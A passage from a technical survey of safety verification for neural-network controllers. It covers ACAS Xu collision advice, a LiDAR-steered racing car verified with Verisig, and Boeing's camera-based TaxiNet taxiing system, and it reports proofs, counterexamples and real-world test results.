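About 15 billion of the 196 billion situations with no earlier advice in force were counterexamples. Many of these were harmless, because ACAS X deliberately waits before giving disruptive advice and can correct itself later. The team therefore proved a second condition, which requires only that later advice could still prevent a near collision. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. Not all of these are dangerous, because the conditions are sufficient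 but not necessary for safety.

Some of the advice would have created a danger of collision. In one case, the pilot's aircraft was climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and an intruder 20 seconds away and 600 feet above it was descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If both had continued, the pilot's aircraft would have passed about 560 feet above the intruder. The table's advice was "do not climb". If the pilot had levelled off immediately, the two aircraft would have passed only about 30 feet apart vertically, unless ACAS X had corrected the advice in time. The developers had found the same problem in simulations and were already fixing it.

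In another case, both aircraft were descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher and descending faster, at 3,000 feet per minute. The advice was to maintain the descent, although an immediate order to climb would have worked. A later order to climb would have come too late, and the strongest later order to descend, at 2,500 feet per minute, would have been too slow to stay below the intruder.

The comparison covers only the points stored in the table. ACAS X interpolates the scores between those points, and Jeannin and colleagues give no guarantee for the interpolated values.

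### Networks that replaced the table

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, gives horizontal advice. It can advise a weak turn of 1.5 degrees per second or a strong turn of 3 degrees per second in either direction, or report "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. An early prototype used a table of more than two gigabytes, which was too large for certified aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes, one for each pairing of five possible previous advisories with nine values of the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has 300 ReLUs.

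In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a verifier that could prove properties of these networks. Checking every combination of ReLU states, zero or active, would require considering 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, so it can leave most ReLUs undecided and split a case in two only when necessary.

The team tested ten properties, most of them on only some of the networks, for a total of 171 checks. Reluplex proved the property in 130 of them, found a violation in 36 and ran out of time in five. Of the violations, 35 concerned a single property, and the team decided this behaviour was acceptable. The other was a real discrepancy between a network and the table, and the team planned to remove it by retraining the network. The solver used rounded arithmetic, so the proofs were not completely rigorous.

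Two of the proved properties do not ensure that the aircraft avoids a near collision. The first, which Reluplex proved for all 42 networks tested, is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The formal version covers only distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, with the intruder flying at least 960 feet per second and the aircraft at least 980. At these speeds, the two come within 500 feet of each other in at most 0.7 seconds, and a strong turn moves the aircraft sideways by about 12 feet in that time. If they are at the same altitude, a near collision will happen even if the network satisfies the property. The second property is that the network advises a strong right turn when an intruder approaches from the left at the same altitude, at a distance of 250 to 400 feet, by which point the near collision has already happened.

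Properties like these describe one output of the network for one set of inputs. They do not specify how the aircraft responds or what the network advises before or after. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, makes the general point that checking a network in isolation cannot establish that the closed loop stays safe over time.

### Near collisions in perfect conditions

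Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the networks and aircraft together as a closed loop. They assumed that the sensors were exact, the aircraft followed every command immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. These assumptions favour safety, so a system that is unsafe under them would be no safer in real flight.

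They worked backwards from the near collisions, first dividing all possible ones into 1,267,200 small sets of positions, speeds and headings. For each set, they computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks there to see whether they would have given the command that led to that set. They repeated this until no earlier state remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded each state to a grid before passing it to the network. The method only needs to run the networks, so it works for networks of any size or type.

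The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the near collisions still happened. In some cases, the aircraft was so slow and the intruder so fast that the first command came too late. In another, the intruder was approaching from behind and the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, but the networks steered it back.

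A third encounter lasted 159 seconds. Shortly before the end, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment, the intruder crossed the line directly behind the aircraft, where the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. This changed the network's input as much as possible, even though the intruder had hardly moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the near collision.

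Random simulation rarely finds such cases. In batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, an average of 17 per batch ended in a near collision when the aircraft flew at the same altitude, and 0.07 when the altitude difference was changing. The original evaluation of the networks, which also used 1.5 million encounters, compared the number of near collisions with and without the system. A system can reduce that number while still causing some new near collisions.

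Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof covers only the version of the networks with rounded inputs. An operator who wanted the guarantee would have to round the inputs in the aircraft too, which would probably reduce performance slightly. The original networks had an unsafe encounter at 964 feet per second.

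### The proved rule applied to the vertical networks

Teuber and colleagues applied VerSAILLE to a related set of networks that give vertical advice. Jeannin and colleagues had already proved a rule about the whole control loop for these networks, so the verifier could check a property that implies safety. Simply splitting the specification could have produced up to 39 trillion queries for the verifier, but Mosaic reduced them to about 19,000.

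There is one network for each previous piece of advice. The check covered intruders in level flight, between 6 and 40 seconds away:

| Previous advice | Result | Unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none |
| Do not descend | safe | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,360 |
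| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 7,846 |

In one unsafe case, the network told the pilot to climb and then to descend steeply, which led to a near collision six seconds later. The list of unsafe regions is complete for intruders in level flight, so engineers could use it to retrain the network or to decide when a fallback controller should take over.

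The two positive results do not show that the networks are safe in every encounter. A partial search found violations for these two networks as well when the intruder was climbing or descending. The check also left out "clear of conflict" outputs, and the rule assumes that the pilot responds immediately. However, the rule can also be too strict. It requires each piece of advice to be safe even if the pilot follows it forever, so later advice might still resolve some encounters in the unsafe regions.

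None of these counts applies to equipment in service. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) also uses the vertical networks as a test case and describes them as proof-of-concept software inspired by early prototypes of ACAS X.

### An agent that may leave the proved rule

The second highway guard, which picks the best-scoring allowed action, comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018). Fulton and Platzer call it justified speculative control and designed it for agents that are still learning. Before each action, the model monitor checks whether the last change in the machine's state fits the model. If it does, the agent may choose only among actions that pass the controller monitor; otherwise, it may choose any action.

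Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent never reaches an unsafe state, even during training, as long as the model describes the environment accurately. They tested this on a simple simulated cruise control, in which a car follows another and can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. After 100,000 training steps, they started the car from each of 12,848 states in which a crash was avoidable:

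| Outcome | Restricted agent | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
| Fell too far behind | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Kept a steady distance | 473 | 72 |

The restriction prevented every crash, but the restricted agent completed its task from fewer than 4 per cent of the starting states. The ordinary agent is a weak comparison because it crashed from more than 80 per cent of them and had evidently learned very little.

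In a second experiment, the simulator moved the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5 per cent, which the model did not allow for. The restricted agent now crashed from between three and seven of the starting states, depending on how long it had trained. In a further test, it crashed from 18 starting states when the probability was 25 per cent and from 41 when it was 50 per cent. A modified agent, rewarded for returning to states that the model describes, crashed from 16 starting states at 25 per cent and from 34 at 50 per cent.

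Fulton and Platzer lift the restriction because once the model has turned out to be wrong, its classification of actions as safe or unsafe is no longer justified. A rule that only allows braking does not help a car whose brakes have failed. But without the restriction, the safety theorem no longer applies, and the agent may take actions that are dangerous under any plausible model. On the wet road in the first section, the model's braking rate was wrong, but braking was still the right action. A Simplex fallback would at least have braked, whereas a speculating agent could accelerate.

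The agent is also supposed to learn what to do in the new situation by trial and error, which takes many attempts. That is possible in simulation, but a real car approaching a lorry has only one attempt. Even if the observations start to fit the model again, the guarantee may not return, because the car may by then be too close to stop, in which case no action can restore the invariant.

### The assumption that the controller knows the true state

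All these results assume that the controller receives the true state. The highway network reads the cars' positions and speeds directly from the simulator. Jeannin and colleagues assume perfect knowledge of both aircraft when they check the table, and Fulton and Platzer assume that the agent observes the entire state. The assumption is still common in recent work. For example, *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) defines the controller as a function from the system's state to an action, with no sensor in between.

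Suppose the two cars in the earlier example are 30 metres apart, both travelling at 20 metres per second, but the sensor reports 40 metres. The rule allows the following car to hold its speed when the gap is above 35 metres, so the guard accepts that action. A network that had passed VerSAILLE could choose the same action, because the proof covers the state the sensor reports, which is safe. If the car in front now brakes as hard as it can, the following car needs five metres more than it has to stop in time, and hits the car in front at about 7 metres per second. Adding 10 metres to every required gap would prevent this crash, but nobody can show from the control rule or the verification of the controller that 10 metres is always enough.

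## A racing car that was verified in the model and crashed in the corridor

If the model also describes the sensor, a safety proof doesn't have to assume that the controller knows the true state. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tried this with an F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale car built for autonomous racing. A neural network steered it through corridors with right-angled turns, using only a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The team tried to prove that the modelled car never gets too close to a wall, and then drove the real car.

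### The car, the walls and the laser

The motion model treats the car as a bicycle whose front wheel can turn by an angle δ. It tracks the position (x, y), the speed v and the heading θ:

- x′ = v·cos θ
- y′ = v·sin θ
- v′ = 1.633·(2.4 − v)
- θ′ = v·tan δ / 0.45

The throttle is fixed, so the speed approaches 2.4 metres per second and the network only steers. It chooses a steering angle of up to 15 degrees to either side ten times a second, so the car travels up to 24 centimetres between decisions. The model leaves out sideways slip, and omitting it made no significant difference to the model's predictions at these speeds.

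A full LiDAR scan has 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart. In the sensor model, each ray returns the distance to the first wall it hits, or 5 metres if no wall is within that range. If the wall is d metres away and the ray makes an angle φ with the shortest line to it, the reading is d/cos φ.

This formula is very sensitive for rays that run almost parallel to a wall. Suppose the wall is one metre away and the car's heading is uncertain by two degrees. The reading for a ray pointing straight at the wall changes by less than a millimetre, but at φ = 75° it can change from 3.86 to 4.45 metres. Near a corner, up to four walls are in range, and the formula for each ray depends on which wall it hits.

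The car starts anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the corridor and drives for 7 seconds, which takes it round one right turn. The property to prove is that the car never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall.

The team trained 16 networks in simulation with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. Training rewarded each step without a crash and penalized sharp steering, because smooth driving is easier to verify. Each network had two layers of 64 or 128 neurons and took 21, 41 or 61 of the rays as input.

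### How Verisig turns a network into a hybrid system

To compute reachable sets for the car and the network together, the team used Verisig, a tool that Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018) had introduced a year earlier. Verisig works with networks built from smooth functions such as tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. In a tanh network, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs to get z and outputs tanh(z).

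Verisig replaces this calculation with a differential equation. Let g(s) = tanh(s·z), where s is an artificial clock that runs from 0 to 1. Then g starts at 0, ends at tanh(z) and changes at the rate

g′ = z·(1 − g²).

All the neurons in a layer share a clock, so each layer becomes one mode of a hybrid system. When the clock reaches 1, the system computes the weighted sums for the next layer, resets the clock and switches to the next mode. After the last layer it has a steering angle, and the system then follows the car's equations for a tenth of a second. The translation is exact, and existing software for hybrid systems can analyse the result.

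That software is Flow*, which represents reachable sets with Taylor models. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026) describes a Taylor model as a polynomial approximation plus an interval that bounds its error. For example, tanh(z) equals z − z³/3 to within 0.004 for any z between −0.5 and 0.5. The polynomials are functions of the starting state, so Flow* keeps track of which steering angle belongs to which position. If it stored separate ranges for position and steering, it would have to allow for the car being in its leftmost position with the steering angle meant for its rightmost.

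The error intervals grow over the 70 decisions in a run, so the reachable set may eventually touch a wall even if no modelled car does. Smaller starting ranges give smaller errors, so the team cut the 20-centimetre range into 0.5-centimetre pieces and verified each separately. If that failed, they tried pieces of 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres.

A failed proof can also reveal a real fault. In one of Verisig's first tests, a simulated car had to build up momentum to climb a hill. The proof succeeded for all starting positions except a small range at one end, and a simulated run that started in that range fell short of the required score.

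### Forty rays out of 1,081

Verisig proved the property for seven of the twelve networks with 21 rays. It ran out of time on four, and the software crashed on the remaining one. With 41 rays, it verified the smaller of two networks on 98 of 100 pieces and did not finish the other two pieces within 24 hours. It verified neither of the networks with 61 rays. Ivanov and colleagues therefore put the limit at about 40 rays.

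The network accounted for about 10 per cent of the verification time. Most of the rest went on the car and the LiDAR model. If a ray hits different walls from different positions in a reachable set, Flow* has to follow each case, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays. For the 41-ray network, each piece took 3.3 hours on average, including about 11 minutes for the network.

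### What closed-loop tools can handle now

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, compares tools for this kind of verification on common hardware. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, applied four tools to 12 benchmarks. The table shows some of the results for three of the tools:

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
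| Quadrotor, 12 state variables | 33 s | 58 min | not proved |
| Double pendulum, less robust network | not proved | 67 s | 14 min |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Same robot, training for robustness | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Spacecraft docking | not proved | no result | not proved |

In the two robot rows, CORA verified the robot about 180 times faster when the robot's network was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. No tool has solved the docking problem for the full set of starting states. The problem has simple physics and only four state variables, but its speed limit is a nonlinear function of position.

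The 2025 competition used the same benchmarks, and the set of solved problems has hardly changed since. All the networks have fewer than a thousand neurons, at most five hidden layers and at most 12 inputs. None of them takes LiDAR or camera data as input, so the results give little evidence about whether tools could now handle more of the racing car's rays.

Tools that check a network on its own can handle much larger networks than closed-loop tools can, and some researchers are adapting these methods to the closed loop. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) puts linear bounds on the physics as well as the network, carries them across time steps, and splits the problem into cases wherever the bounds are too loose. Graphics processors can work on many cases at once. The paper reports significant improvements over earlier tools but still describes scalability as the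 central obstacle.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that Verisig and similar tools cannot be applied directly to a network that takes camera images as input, because they have to analyze every part of the loop, including the camera. The paper replaces the camera with a second network that predicts the image from the car's state.

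### 240 runs in a real corridor

Ivanov and colleagues drove the real car with each of the twelve 21-ray networks in a corridor with the same dimensions as the one in the model. Each network made ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten in the unmodified corridor. The team counted a run as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is easier to meet than the 0.3-metre distance required in the proof.

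With the surfaces covered, 109 of the 120 runs were safe. In the unmodified corridor, only 76 were. The table groups the networks by how the verification went:

| Verification result | Networks | Safe, surfaces covered | Safe, unmodified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved with 0.5 cm pieces | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Proved only with 0.2 cm pieces | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Not proved | 5 | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

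One network in the middle row was safe in none of its ten unmodified runs and the other in only 2, despite a proof that both always keep the car away from the walls. Two of the networks that Verisig could not verify were safe in 8 runs each, and the one that had crashed the software was safe in 9.

The LiDAR caused the crashes. When a laser beam hits a shiny surface at an angle, it may bounce away instead of returning to the sensor, which then reports no obstacle in that direction, so a wall one metre away can look like open space. The sensor model does not allow for this, so the proof did not apply. Covering the surfaces did not remove every fault, and the team attributes the remaining crashes to the faults that were left.

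When the surfaces were covered, the verified networks were safe in 91 per cent of runs and the unverified ones in 90 per cent, so having a proof made no visible difference. Ivanov and colleagues nonetheless conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour under these conditions. Their counts do show that the model describes the covered corridor fairly well.

The size of the pieces was more informative. A network that needs smaller pieces tends to react more strongly to small changes in its input, and the two networks that needed them did very badly once rays went missing. But both were trained with DDPG, while all five networks in the top row were trained with TD3, so the training algorithm may explain the difference just as well. In the unmodified corridor, the TD3 networks were safe in 54 of 60 runs and the DDPG networks in 22 of 60.

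### What ten runs can establish

Nine safe runs out of ten suggest a success rate of 90 per cent, but other rates could easily produce the same result. A 95 per cent confidence interval is the usual way to express this uncertainty. It leaves out rates that would make the result too unlikely. If the true rate were 55.5 per cent, nine or more safe runs would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time. If it were 99.7 per cent, nine or fewer would be about as rare. The interval therefore runs from about 55 per cent to above 99 per cent.

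| Safe runs out of 10 | 95% confidence interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 31% |
| 2 | 3 to 56% |
| 8 | 44 to 97% |
| 9 | 55 to 99.7% |
| 10 | 69 to 100% |

Ten runs are enough to distinguish the network that always crashed from those that were safe nine times, but too few to show whether a network with nine safe runs is better than one with eight. Even ten safe runs out of ten are compatible with a crash rate of almost one in three.

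Pooling all 120 runs with covered surfaces narrows the interval to roughly 84 to 95 per cent, assuming every network has the same success rate. That is still far from safe, because a car that gets round each corner 90 per cent of the time completes a four-corner lap only about two times in three. The intervals also apply only to this corridor, because another building would have different reflective surfaces.

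### Putting the missing rays into the model

The team could reproduce the crashes in simulation by removing five rays around the turn. They did this for four networks:

| Network | Safe in simulation with missing rays | Safe in the unmodified corridor |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 24% | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer, no. 2 | 51% | 4 of 10 |
| TD3, 64 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 75% | 9 of 10 |
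| TD3, 128 neurons per layer, no. 1 | 83% | 9 of 10 |

Neither algorithm produced a network that could cope with missing rays, even when the training included them. Ivanov and colleagues left this as an open problem.

Widening the sensor model to let any of the 21 rays go missing at any moment would not have fixed the proofs either. Each position would then allow about two million different scans, and even a tool that could check them all would find that these networks crash. The model needs to describe which rays go missing and where, which requires data from the corridor.

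Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, trained six new networks for the same car and compared three sensor models. The first added a little noise to the ideal model, the second dropped five random rays for a whole run, and the third was a generative network trained on the real scans. They simulated 50,000 runs for each combination of network and sensor model and calculated how much farther from the wall than required the car stayed in 90 per cent of runs.

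All six networks had a positive margin with the ideal sensor and a negative one with the other two sensors. Their ranking also changed. A developer who relied on the ideal model would have chosen the network with the largest margin there, 9 centimetres, but that network did worst with the learned sensor, falling 12 centimetres short. The network that did best with the learned sensor had ranked second to last in the ideal model.

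The learned sensor was also the most realistic of the three. For every network, its scans led to steering commands much closer to those from real scans than the ideal model's scans did, while dropping random rays hardly improved on the ideal model.

Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, returned from simulation to proof and added two networks to the 2019 set-up. The first, trained on 115 real runs, predicts which rays will go missing at each position. The second, a small "denoiser", turns a faulty scan back into a clean one before it reaches the controller. The controller didn't need retraining.

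With both networks in the loop, Verisig proved that the car gets round the right turn safely from anywhere in the full 20-centimetre range. The proof had 8,236 pieces, which took an average of three hours each to check. Checking them one after another would take almost three years, so the team used a server with 95 cores.

This answers the open problem, but only within the new model. The fault predictor predicted every ray correctly in 87 per cent of the scans. Larger predictors reached 98 and 100 per cent, but the team had to choose one small enough for Verisig to handle. A seven-second run contains 70 scans, so on average about nine of them differ from the prediction in at least one ray. The accuracy figures come from the training data, because there were too few runs to set some aside for a test. The predictor may do worse on new runs.

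The controller in the proof was also one of the TD3 networks that had already been safe in nine of ten unmodified runs. Even a perfect denoiser could hardly have shown an improvement in ten more runs. Waite and colleagues left the test on the real car to future work.

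## An aircraft that taxis by camera, modelled from its network's error counts

Verisig could work with the racing car's laser sensor because the sensor was modelled by a formula, even though the formula was wrong about shiny walls. Nobody has such a formula for a camera. A colour image of 360 by 200 pixels has 216,000 numbers, and most combinations of them are meaningless noise. A proof would need a description of which images the camera can produce from a given spot on a runway, and those depend on the sun, the clouds, the paint and the tyre marks. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) gives this missing link between position and image as one reason why formal verification remains impractical for camera-based controllers.

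One way around this, mentioned in the previous section, is to replace the camera with a second network that generates the images. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark that joins an image generator to a controller for a taxiing aircraft. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's offset from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers that vary the picture. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) point out in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* that a guarantee obtained this way applies to the real system only as far as the generated images are faithful.

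In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues counted how often a network misjudged the aircraft's position. Their model uses those counts in place of the camera and the network, so it contains no images.

### TaxiNet and its controller

Boeing's experimental taxiing system steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its 24-layer neural network, TaxiNet, uses each camera image to estimate the cross-track error (the distance from the centre line in metres) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's heading and the line). A conventional controller uses the two estimates to steer. TaxiNet's estimates were wrong by an average of 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees on 11,108 test images.

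The two safety requirements are that the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and that its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line. Beyond that angle, the aircraft would be hard to bring back.

To get a model with finitely many states, Păsăreanu and colleagues divided the 16 metres of width into five bands and the 70 degrees of heading into three (left, straight and right). The controller can go straight on, turn left or turn right. If an aircraft heading straight turns right, it moves one band to the right and is now heading right. If it then goes straight on, it moves another band to the right. If it turns left instead, it stays in its band and is heading straight again. A second right turn in a row would break the heading limit. The model ignores speed, and its steps have no fixed length in seconds or metres.

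### A table of errors in place of the network

Developers often summarise a network's mistakes in a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often each true value led to each reported value. This is TaxiNet's table for heading:

| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right | Total images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
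| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

TaxiNet recognised a straight heading in 4,748 of 7,035 images, so in the model it reports a straight heading as "straight" with probability 0.675, "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021. A second table does the same for position. The model treats position and heading errors as independent, although the team notes that a joint table would be more precise.

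Together with the controller and the rules of motion, these tables form a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, can calculate the chance that the chain reaches an unsafe state within a given number of steps. For 30 steps, this took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. The network's size does not affect the calculation, because even a network with billions of weights would need only three rows in the heading table.

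### The first three steps by hand

Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. According to the position table, TaxiNet reports the centre band with probability 0.842, a band to the right with 0.148 and a band to the left with 0.010. The controller goes straight on if the reports are "centre" and "straight", or if the reported heading would correct the reported offset, as when the aircraft seems to be right of the line but heading left. The probability of going straight on is therefore

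0.842 × 0.675 + 0.148 × 0.304 + 0.010 × 0.021 ≈ 0.614.

The aircraft turns right with probability 0.266, mostly because TaxiNet outputs a left heading and the controller then steers to correct it. It turns left with probability 0.121.

The aircraft breaks the heading limit at the second step only if it turns the same way again. After a right turn, it is one band to the right and heading right. The controller turns right again if TaxiNet outputs "centre" and "left", which has a probability of 0.339 × 0.107, or about 0.036. Rarer combinations of outputs raise the probability of a second right turn to 0.037. The chance of two right turns in a row is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or just under 1 per cent. The chance of two left turns is only about five in a million, because TaxiNet classifies left headings much more reliably than right ones. Almost all of the risk therefore comes from the 211 images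 in which the aircraft was heading right and TaxiNet classified the heading as left.

The aircraft needs at least three steps to leave the taxiway, for example by turning right once and then going straight twice. The probabilities of these three commands are 0.266, 0.199 and 0.172. The risk of leaving the taxiway by the third step is their product plus the tiny chance of leaving on the left, which comes to 0.9 per cent.

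### A guard that rejects suspect images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that checks the network's internal values for each image. A learning algorithm had searched a separate set of 5,554 images for patterns in these values associated with errors of more than a metre or 5 degrees. One pattern of eight inequalities matched 755 images, and TaxiNet was wrong on all of them.

Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed the guard, or 82 per cent. The last two rows of the table repeat the hand calculation with the error counts for these images:

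| | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct heading band | 70% | 76% |
| Correct position band | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Heading limit broken by step two | 0.98% | 0.43% |
| Aircraft off the taxiway by step three | 0.91% | 0.40% |

A modest gain in accuracy more than halves both risks, partly because the guard removes many of the most harmful errors. Without the guard, TaxiNet classified 10.7 per cent of the images with a heading to the right as "left". Among such images that passed the guard, the figure was 4.8 per cent.

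When an image fails the check, the system takes another one, and after ten failures in a row it aborts. The model gives every attempt the same 17.9 per cent chance of failing, so the probability of ten failures in a row is about one in 30 million. But an image of the same tarmac taken a moment later is almost identical, so it will probably fail too. If every repeat failed, the system would abort at 17.9 per cent of its steps. The modelled aircraft also stays still during the repeats, while a real one would keep rolling.

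### Confidence intervals for three moves

The probabilities in the tables are estimates from a limited number of images. To find out how much this matters, the team used FACT, a program that turns the counts into a confidence interval for the final risk. FACT could not get beyond a horizon of four steps within two hours. The model's counter starts at one, so this horizon allows only three moves, just enough for the aircraft to leave the taxiway.

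To get even that far, the team had to leave out of the model every error that never occurred in the data. TaxiNet did not report "right" for any of the 2,101 images with a left heading, so the model treats this error as impossible. As with the 300 braking tests in the first section, the data show only that the error's rate is below about 0.14 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The team compared models with and without the unobserved errors for the heading limit on a shorter horizon, and the intervals hardly differed.

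A confidence interval for a band also covers only the average error rate within it. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) therefore widen the intervals to allow for differences in the error rate across each band.

### Bright and dark images

The analysis assumes that the test images are representative of those the aircraft will meet, and that the mix of images does not change over time. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) examined this by splitting Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91 per cent on the bright images and 54 per cent on the dark ones.

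They built a separate error table for each group, this time with joint entries for position and heading, and calculated the risk of straying too far from the centre line within 40 steps. The figures are worst cases for an aircraft with at least a 90 per cent chance of starting centred and straight:

| Lighting | Risk within 40 steps |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
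| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Drawn at random at every step | 30.7% |

The last row corresponds to the original method, which puts all the images into one table. Its risk estimate is close to the average across bright and dark runs. The accuracy figures imply that about 43 per cent of the images were bright, and if the same share of runs were bright throughout and the rest dark throughout, the overall risk would be about 33 per cent. But the estimate is ten times too high for a run in bright light and little more than half the true figure for a run in the dark, so an airport that used the system only at dusk could not rely on the estimate.

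Separate tables help only with conditions someone has thought to separate, and each table needs its own images. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) also checks the finished guarantee against data from the place of deployment.

### Errors that last for several images

Even within one kind of lighting, the Markov chain draws a new error at every step, as if consecutive images were unrelated. But they show nearly the same scene, so whatever misled the network in one image is probably still visible in the next.

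The two-step calculation multiplied 0.266, the chance of a first right turn, by 0.037, the chance of a second, which is correct only if the two errors are independent. If conditions such as a shadow stay the same for both images, and every condition that causes the second error also causes the first, the risk is 3.7 per cent, almost four times the calculated figure. If no condition causes both errors, the risk is practically zero. The published tables are compatible with either figure, because they count single images and contain no information about sequences.

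*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) describes driving simulations that varied how often a car failed to detect the vehicle ahead and how long each failure lasted. Raising the detection rate above about 75 per cent did not reduce collisions further. The length of the longest failure mattered much more, and if failures were short enough, the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate. In another test, with a pedestrian crossing the road, frequent tracking losses were also dangerous, because the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed.

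*The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception in automated driving, addresses the same mismatch. The hazards it considers arise from sequences of errors, such as when rain causes several wrong position estimates in a row, but developers evaluate the network one image at a time. One remedy for TaxiNet would be to record whole taxiing runs and count how often each error follows another.

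### A search for failures in a flight simulator

Simulating whole runs avoids the independence assumption, because the simulator renders each image from the aircraft's actual position and keeps the same sun and clouds throughout. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) did this for an earlier version of TaxiNet, using the flight simulator X-Plane and VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for conditions under which a system fails.

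Each run lasted 30 seconds. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centre line and up to 30 degrees off course, at a random time of day and in random weather. It had to come within 1.5 metres of the line in the first 10 seconds and then stay there. Over more than 4,000 runs, it met this requirement in 55.2 per cent and left the runway in 9.1 per cent. When the team replayed the failures and gave the controller the true position and heading, the aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network's errors had caused the failures.

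The team then looked for causes by plotting performance against each condition. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning and at a point about 1,450 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and interrupts the markings. It also did badly on clear afternoons, although the images were bright. The team noticed that the aircraft's shadow moved into view shortly after noon, and that clouds made it much fainter. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon problem disappeared. The shadow stays in view from one image to the next, so it can cause lasting errors that the Markov chain leaves out.

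The search also provided better training data. A network trained on images from the full range of conditions met the requirement in 82 per cent of runs. Spreading the training conditions more evenly raised this to 83 per cent and cut the share of runs leaving the runway to 0.6 per cent. With extra images from the crossing and the start of the runway, 86 per cent of runs met the requirement and 0.5 per cent left the runway, but performance elsewhere on the runway got worse. In another attempt, adding images of the crossing to an existing training set lowered the success rate from 82 to 73 per cent. Fremont and colleagues state that a failure rate of 14 per cent is clearly too high for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a prototype not intended for deployment.

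### Working backwards from the runway's edge

Random runs can miss failures that occur only from a few starting positions. Chakraborty and Bansal instead calculated the set of all starting states from which the aircraft would leave the runway, using a version of the task in which a light aircraft taxis at 5 metres per second. Their method has three steps:

1. They laid a grid over the aircraft's offset, its distance along the runway and its heading, with 101 values for each. This gives about a million states.
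2. For each state, X-Plane supplied the image, and the network and controller supplied the steering command.
3. With these commands, they calculated the smallest distance to the runway's edge that the aircraft would reach from each state, counting positions beyond the edge as negative. If the result is zero or less, the state is unsafe.

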